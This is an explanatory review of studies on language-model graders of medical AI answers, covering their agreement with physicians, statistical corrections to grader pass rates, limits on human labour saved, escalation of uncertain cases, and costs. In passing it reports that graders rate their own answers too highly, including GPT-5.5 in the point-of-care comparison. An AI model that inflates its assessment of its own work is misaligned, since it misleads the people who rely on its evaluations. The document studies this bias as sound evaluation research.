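Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a grader on real conversations at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Over five months, 112 surgical patients had 1,285 exchanges with an AI assistant about matters such as fasting, medication and recovery. Two physicians independently placed each exchange in one of four categories:

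- a question within the assistant's remit, answered well
- a question within its remit, answered badly
- a question outside its remit, handled properly
- a question outside its remit that it should not have answered

The physicians discussed any disagreements, and a third physician joined when necessary. The grader followed the same decision steps and had the clinic's approved guidance, including the passages the assistant had retrieved. The researchers refined the grader's prompt on 132 simulated questions, then left it unchanged. The grader chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges (κ 0.85). The grader and the assistant were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have shared some errors, but comparison with the physicians' verdicts would have exposed many of them.

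Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments for their ophthalmology study, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*. Four models answered the questions, and an ophthalmologist wrote a reference answer to each question. Two open-weight models judged every model's answer against the reference, and a third broke ties. To check these judgments, the ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers.

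| Quality | Jury and ophthalmologist (κ) | Jury and trainee (κ) | Ophthalmologist and trainee (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The jury agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other about accuracy, but less about completeness. The accuracy figures are probably too high, partly because Bulla and colleagues deliberately included many answers that the jury had marked wrong, which tends to raise kappa. The ophthalmologist had also written the references that the jury used, but the trainee, who had not, agreed with the jury almost as well.

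*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) reduced the grader's task to checking for particular facts. For each of 30 patients at Stanford's hospital, senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. A jury of ten models then voted on whether each machine-written summary included each fact.

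Seven physicians made the same checks, and their majority verdict served as the standard. On summaries from one system, the jury's kappa against that standard was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for an average physician against the other six. On summaries from a second system, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than the average physician's. The margins of error are wide, with 90 facts per system, but the jury passed a test for being no more than 0.10 worse than a physician. It also did substantially better than any of its members, unlike the juries in the Rwandan and German studies. However accurate it was, a jury of this kind would miss the omission of a fourth important fact because it wasn't asked to check for one.

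### What separates the two groups

All three studies with close agreement asked narrow questions. The ophthalmology results show how much narrowness can matter, since one jury did well on accuracy and poorly on completeness for the same answers. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* gives another example, in which a blinded physician agreed with a grader's check of diagnoses in 96.5% of 200 cases.

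Williams and colleagues contrast their general rubric with the specific yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation in HealthBench. GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 HealthBench criteria that OpenAI evaluated.

A yes-or-no question is easier to grade when it specifies exactly what to look for, such as "Does the summary mention the follow-up appointment?" The German graders also gave yes-or-no verdicts on the patient letters, but their question was broad because they had to look for any clinical error, and most combinations missed more errors than the chosen one did. Adding the rules from the experts' training made all the German models' scores less accurate, so longer definitions don't necessarily help.

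The three studies also gave graders approved guidance, reference answers or a list of facts to check against. The Rwandan graders had only a rubric and examples. Because the studies with close agreement combined narrow questions with supplied answers, they can't show how much each contributed. The ophthalmology study's completeness rating had less of both advantages, since the jury compared the answer with the patient's message instead of the reference. The best separate evidence that references help is Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, which was outside medicine.

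Language explains only part of the disagreement between model graders and clinicians. Philipp's best grader came close to physicians in German, so German alone can't account for the poor results on clinical texts. In Rwanda, switching from English to Kinyarwanda increased the average gap between grader and clinicians by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and only 0.05 for Claude. GPT-OSS came closer to the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English.

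Missing local knowledge could plausibly explain why the graders failed on demographic bias, but it isn't a general explanation, because they did not fail in the same way on the criterion about understanding the local context.

A stronger model clearly helps, all else being equal. On the German flashcards, kappa ranged from 0.33 for the weakest grader to 0.69 for the strongest. But *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger model can't replace a clear standard. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had no reference when they compared pairs of answers to real questions from American physicians, and 149 physicians compared the same pairs within their own specialties.

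The graders generally agreed with the specialists about which of four AI systems was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation between their rankings and the specialists' was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers too highly. For a jury of the three, the correlation was −0.07. With only four systems to rank, a few swaps change these correlations a lot, and the specialists agreed only modestly with one another. The company that made the winning system also ran the data collection, though independent researchers did the analysis.

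Weaker models succeeded on better-defined tasks. The Mayo Clinic's grader was an older, inexpensive model, and the ophthalmology jury included Qwen3-235B, one of the models that did poorly on the German clinical texts. The difference between the two groups therefore seems to come more from narrow questions and supplied answers than from model strength.

A grader's measured agreement with a panel also depends on how the experts' verdicts are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but the same verdicts agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

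The majority vote of seven physicians at Stanford cancelled out many individual mistakes, which gave the jury a clear target. The German study used a stricter rule, counting a passage as wrong if either of its two oncologists found a serious error. This rule is sensible for safety, but it probably included errors that were hard to spot, some of which one oncologist working alone would also have missed.

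Physicians often disagree about AI answers, and a whole panel can be wrong. In a South African study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) asked their most senior specialists to review 20 cases where an expert panel and a group of language models had disagreed most about the diagnosis. The senior specialists' verdicts suggested that the models had done better than the panel. The models were diagnosing patients, not grading answers, so this is only indirect evidence about model graders.

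### Ranking systems and clearing single answers

The same grader can be good enough for comparing systems and too unreliable for approving one answer. The Mayo Clinic results show this when the four categories become two, correct and incorrect:

| | Grader says correct | Grader says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians say correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians say incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
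| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The physicians judged that the assistant handled 72.2% of exchanges correctly, and the grader's figure was 71.1%. The grader marked 50 correct exchanges as incorrect and 35 incorrect ones as correct, so its 85 mistakes largely cancelled out in the total. A clinic could therefore have used this grader to track the assistant's overall accuracy with little loss.

The grader's mistakes don't cancel out for a single patient. It approved 35 of the 357 bad responses, or 9.8%, which is close to the share of errors that the German grader missed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the texts and errors were different. But both studies found that about one bad passage or response in ten got through, even though one reported a kappa of 0.85 and the other warned against replacing experts.

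Bad responses made up 3.8% of those that the Mayo Clinic's grader approved. That share depends on both the grader's error rates and how many of the assistant's responses are bad. If half of the assistant's responses were bad and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the share would be about 9%.

Rankings are safer only if the grader's bias affects all systems about equally. On the German flashcards, four of the five models that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other families did. The two best models were only 9 points apart in the physicians' grading, so a bias in that range could reverse their order. Comparisons of original and revised answers carry a similar risk if the grader favours longer answers and the revisions are longer.

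A judge that approves individual answers must also recognise when it can't judge one. Philipp and colleagues allowed physicians and graders to abstain. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders that matched the physicians best, never abstained, so they would not have referred any difficult answers to a person.

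Requiring several model graders to agree can reduce the number of inappropriate answers approved. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model graders and two independent clinicians judged the same 50 items. GPT-5.5 alone approved 17 that the stricter clinician considered inappropriate. Requiring all four graders to approve cut this to eight or nine, still about one in six of the items judged.

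Pakull and colleagues suggest using a grader to flag texts for clinicians to review, which can save much of the clinicians' time. As with revised answers, the clinicians also need to check a sample of the texts the grader cleared, or nobody will see the errors it missed.

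## Using a small panel to correct a large set of model grades

The Mayo Clinic's grader reported nearly the right overall accuracy because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happened to cancel. These errors won't always cancel, but an organiser can measure both kinds and adjust the grader's total for them. This requires a *calibration set*, typically a few hundred answers that both a panel and the grader have judged. The grader then judges thousands more alone.

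The panel could also check a random sample of answers and ignore the model grader. A correction is worthwhile only if it does better than this simpler method, which it often fails to do.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). It judges a large set of answers, 70% of which are correct. It accepts nine-tenths of the correct answers, or 63% of the whole set. It also accepts three-tenths of the incorrect ones, or another 9%. The grader therefore reports an accuracy of 72%. In general,

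raw = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving this for the true accuracy gives the correction:

corrected = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the result is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 70%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

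The denominator measures how well the grader separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A grader that accepts 60% of each has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The formula also assumes the panel's grades are correct, so the panel's mistakes carry over into the corrected figure.

An imperfect grader's raw figure is correct only when the true accuracy is at one particular level, which is 75% for this grader. The figure is too high when true accuracy is below that level and too low when it is above. For the Mayo Clinic's grader, the level was about 65%, close to the assistant's true accuracy of 72%. If the assistant had improved to 90%, the same grader's raw figure would have been about 86%.

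### Why more grading doesn't remove the uncertainty

The corrected figure is an estimate, and its variance has three parts:

variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n
+ (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀
+ true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁]
/ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that help when there are few answers.

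Suppose the grader judges 2,000 answers on its own, and the calibration set has 140 correct answers and 60 incorrect ones. The corrected accuracy is then 70%, give or take 8.8 percentage points. If the grader judged an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be 8.2 points.

Grading more answers with the model shrinks only the first part of the variance, the uncertainty about how often the grader accepts an answer. It doesn't show how often the grader is wrong to accept one. With 60 incorrect answers to go by, the specificity could plausibly be from 58% to 82%, and only more human judgments can narrow that range. The division at the end also nearly triples the variance for this grader, and would multiply it by 25 for one with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6.

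Intervals are also wide on real data. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six models won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

The mix of correct and incorrect calibration answers has a small effect on the margin. Lee and colleagues suggest judging ten of each first, then using the grader's error rates on those to choose the mix for the rest. In the example, the best mix is about 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers, which reduces the margin only from 8.2 points to 8.0. Finding 20 more incorrect answers also takes work, because people have to check answers to know which are incorrect. Picking them from the answers that the grader rejected would make its specificity look far too high.

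### Originals and revisions need separate calibration

Suppose the same grader judges a set of original answers and two different sets of revisions. Its sensitivity is 0.9 throughout.

| Answers | True accuracy | Specificity | Grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 70% | 0.7 | 72% |
| Revisions that correct mistakes | 80% | 0.7 | 78% |
| Revisions that only improve the style | 70% | 0.6 | 75% |

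A real improvement of 10 points appears as 6. In the last row, the new style makes the grader accept more incorrect answers, so accuracy seems to rise by 3 points even though it hasn't changed. This is a realistic danger because length, formatting and confident wording can strongly sway graders.

Correcting the last row with the error rates measured on the original answers increases the false gain from 3 points to 5. The formula gives (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 75%. The correction treats the gain as a real change that the grader understated, and so enlarges it. With the correct specificity, the result is (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, or 70%.

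The panel therefore needs to judge a sample of the revisions as well as a sample of the originals. Lee and colleagues recognise that length and style can change a grader's error rates, and suggest estimating those rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction based on error rates, with a version for graders that judge some kinds of answer better than others.

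Calibrating the model grader separately for each version takes many human judgments. If each corrected figure has a margin of error of 8.8 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 12.5 points. Even 400 human judgments, 200 for each version, would not be enough to reliably distinguish a 10-point improvement from no improvement.

### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is a simpler correction that subtracts the grader's average error on the calibration set from its raw score, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the panel accepts 140 of 200 calibration answers and the grader accepts 144 of the same 200. The grader's acceptance rate is 2 percentage points too high, so a raw score of 72% becomes 70%.

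The method also works for scores. If a grader's helpfulness scores average 0.4 points higher than the panel's on the same answers, the organiser subtracts 0.4 from the grader's average on the large set. The sensitivity and specificity correction can also be used for scores, but it needs an error rate for every combination of true and reported score, so it requires more calibration answers.

A tuned version relies on the grader only as far as it has proved useful:

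estimate = panel's pass rate on the calibration set
+ λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − grader's pass rate on the calibration set)

If the calibration set happens to contain unusually good answers, the grader will probably pass a larger share of them than of the other answers, and the second line will lower the estimate. The weight λ (lambda) controls how much it lowers it. The formula doesn't use the grader's results when λ is 0, and it is the simple subtraction when λ is 1. The best weight in the running example is about 0.57.

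The table gives the 95% margins that the published formulas imply for that example, with 200 human judgments:

| Method | 2,000 further grader verdicts | Unlimited grader verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's 200 judgments alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.8 points | ±8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | ±5.0 points |

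The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse than ignoring the grader. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, provided the calibration answers are a random sample and the grader is imperfect. The correction uses the calibration set only to learn about the grader, and ignores the fact that the panel accepted 70% of the answers in that set.

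Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They used a tenth of the votes for calibration. The average width of the 90% intervals was 76 to 96 points for the sensitivity and specificity correction, 35 to 44 for simple prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 for the tuned version and two equivalent methods.

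But that calibration set contained only 41 to 49 human votes. By the standard formula, those votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so even the best correction doesn't seem to have improved on them. In theory, the tuned version never does worse than human judgments alone if its weight is right, but a few dozen votes are too few to estimate that weight well. These graders were also weak. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance and 2 is perfect.

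For revisions, an organiser can apply prediction-powered inference directly to the change in accuracy. The panel judges both versions of each answer in its sample and records +1 for a wrong answer made right, −1 for a right answer made wrong, and 0 otherwise. The organiser scores the grader's verdicts on both versions the same way, then applies the usual correction. Using the same answers for both versions reduces the variance because most answers don't change between right and wrong. In the earlier example of a hundred revisions, with 9 answers fixed and 14 spoiled, the panel's own estimate of the change would have about half the variance of an estimate from two unrelated samples of the same size.

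### When the calibration answers differ from the rest

Lee and colleagues know that their correction can be less precise, but they defend it because people often build a calibration set once and reuse it for months while the answers change. In a simulation, they kept the true accuracy of the new answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while the sensitivity and specificity correction was not. The simulation assumed that the grader's error rates were the same on both sets of answers.

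The revision example shows what each method can and can't handle. Here the organiser calibrates on the originals and applies the result to the revisions:

| Revisions | True accuracy | Prediction-powered inference | Sensitivity and specificity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mistakes | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Only improve the style | 70% | 73% | 75% |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is exact when only the accuracy of the answers changes. If a change in style alters the grader's error rates, both methods give wrong results, and the sensitivity and specificity correction has the larger error.

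Chen and colleagues leave changes of this kind to future work, and the two papers assume different ways of collecting the calibration set, so they don't really contradict each other. Tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice if people can judge a random sample of the answers being evaluated, because the calibration answers then don't differ systematically from the rest. If an organiser has to reuse an old calibration set, the sensitivity and specificity correction is safer as long as the grader makes the same mistakes as before. Revising the answers is likely to change those mistakes, so it is worth paying for a fresh sample.

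### When a grader saves human labour

Lee and colleagues also worked out when their correction is more precise than using the same number of human judgments to check the answers directly. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to be more precise. Even at 90%, it is more precise only when the true accuracy lies between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so a small direct sample is already precise.

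None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers. Whether a grader saves labour therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Eight models answered up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and each model graded the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs of grader and answering model. The graders saw the question and the chosen option but not the correct answer. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 MMMU-Pro questions with images.

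Only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than a direct check of the same precision, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where 100 human labels gave the same precision as 145 in a direct check. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 100 labels were only as precise as 25 in a direct check, even though 84% of Claude's verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

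For these figures, Choi and colleagues assumed unlimited free grading and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect calibration answers, which favours the graders. But they tested only the sensitivity and specificity correction, so their result is good evidence against using that correction to save labour on such questions, and much weaker evidence against using a grader at all.

### The most a grader can save

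Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derived a limit that covers every unbiased correction of pass-or-fail verdicts, including tuned prediction-powered inference. With unlimited grading, each human judgment can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

judgments, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the panel's. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.375, so 200 human judgments can do the work of at most 320.

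Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the grader agrees with the panel no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a grader can at best halve the number of human judgments needed, however many answers it grades. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader makes 10 mistakes. If the grader's mistakes are all wrong acceptances, it accepts every answer and its verdicts contain no information. If they are all wrong rejections, it rejects 20 answers, only half of which are wrong. Even then, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human judgments with the grader are as informative as 180 without it.

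The proof assumes that people check a random sample of answers. Comparing the grader with the model also makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, the grader can make far fewer mistakes than the model, and the limit rises. For a grader that makes half as many mistakes, the limit is four instead of two.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on MT-Bench and MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest models. The experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on the date because it is about how a grader compares with the model it is judging.

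The formula also shows how little a high rate of agreement can be worth:

| Grader | Agreement with the panel | Work done by 100 human judgments, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Invented grader with a kappa of 0.32, from the section on agreement | 85% | 112 |
| Grader in this section's running example | 84% | 160 |
| Mayo Clinic's grader | 93% | 335 |

The Mayo Clinic's grader could check answers against approved guidance. The limit of two applies to a grader that has no such guidance and is grading a model as strong as itself.

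The formula can also be applied to Choi and colleagues' result on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If all its verdicts are pooled, the sensitivity and specificity correction makes 100 human labels only as informative as about 25. Tuned prediction-powered inference could make them as informative as up to 124, so a poor grader can still save a little labour if the organiser uses that method.

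### Sending only uncertain cases to people

All these methods estimate an average, so they don't show which individual answers the grader got wrong. To find those errors, an organiser can accept the grader's decisions where its confidence is high and send the remaining answers to people.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the dividing line for pairwise comparisons. A model's stated confidence was far too high, so they measured confidence by having the grader simulate several people, usually five. For each person, they gave the grader examples of that person's choices and asked for a verdict. They treated confidence as low when the verdicts differed.

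They then set a threshold using about 500 comparisons that people had already judged:

1. Choose a target, such as 85% agreement with the human majority.
2. Start with a very high threshold, so that the grader decides only the cases it is surest about. Count how often it disagrees with people on those cases.
3. Calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the number of cases.
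4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that upper estimate exceeds 15%.

The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the grader will agree with people on at least 85% of the new cases it decides. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the method met this target in 91% of 1,000 trials and decided 63% of the cases. When GPT-4 had to decide every case, it agreed with people 78% of the time.

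Jung and colleagues passed low-confidence cases from cheap models to stronger ones, and left a case undecided if the strongest model also had low confidence. The natural next step is to send the undecided cases to people, though they will find them hard too. Human judges agreed with the majority on 90% of the cases the models decided and 82% of the cases left undecided.

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases resembling the new ones, although it still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on some models' answers and tested on others'. It covers the decided cases as a group, so the grades can disagree with people on up to 15% of them, and the rate may be much higher for any one type of answer. It also covers only agreement with people, which isn't the same as accuracy.

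The grader's confidence must also fall as the risk of disagreement rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this may not hold in practice and proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence. The requirement is likely to fail on revised answers, because a fluent revision can make a grader both confident and wrong. People should still check a sample of the decided cases.

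Estimating overall accuracy requires checking more than the uncertain cases, because those are harder than the rest. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size, and combined the results. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The method works even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, and it doesn't need a model grader.

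### What the methods cost

The table shows the cheapest way to estimate an accuracy of about 70% to within 3 points, using the Rwandan prices of $9.17 per human assessment and about $0.12 per answer graded by Claude. The weaker grader is the one in the running example, and the stronger one has the error rates of the Mayo Clinic's grader.

| Method | Human assessments | Grader verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
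| People alone | 897 | 0 | $8,200 |
| Weaker grader, tuned prediction-powered inference | 610 | 4,100 | $6,100 |
| Weaker grader, sensitivity and specificity correction | 1,640 | 18,600 | $17,300 |
| Stronger grader, tuned prediction-powered inference | 310 | 4,200 | $3,300 |
| Stronger grader, sensitivity and specificity correction | 440 | 7,200 | $4,900 |

These are large-sample calculations, and the two rows for the sensitivity and specificity correction also assume that finding the ideal mix of calibration answers costs nothing. The weaker grader cuts the cost by about a quarter with one method but doubles it with the other. The stronger grader cuts the cost with both. If two clinicians assess every answer at $9.17 each, the human part of each cost doubles.

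Whether a small statistical advantage is worth having also depends on the price of human work. For Choi and colleagues' six favourable pairs, the human label price above which the grader became cheaper than a direct check ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $9.17 per label, using the grader would save money for five of the six pairs.

Deciding every case costs far more than estimating an average. Having people assess all of 10,000 comparisons would cost $91,700. If a grader could decide 63% of them, as in Jung and colleagues' test, people would assess the remaining 3,700 or so, plus 500 for calibration. That would cost about $38,000 plus the grader's fees. The test used ordinary chatbot conversations, and a grader might decide a smaller share of clinical cases.

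*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates the cost of having humans assess AI answers across Rwanda, which has about 60,000 community health workers. If each worker asked an AI system one question every working day, assessing all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. At the full fee, assessing a random sample of 897 answers each month would cost about $99,000 a year. The sample would show how accurate the answers were each month, but nearly all the wrong ones would still reach health workers unchecked.
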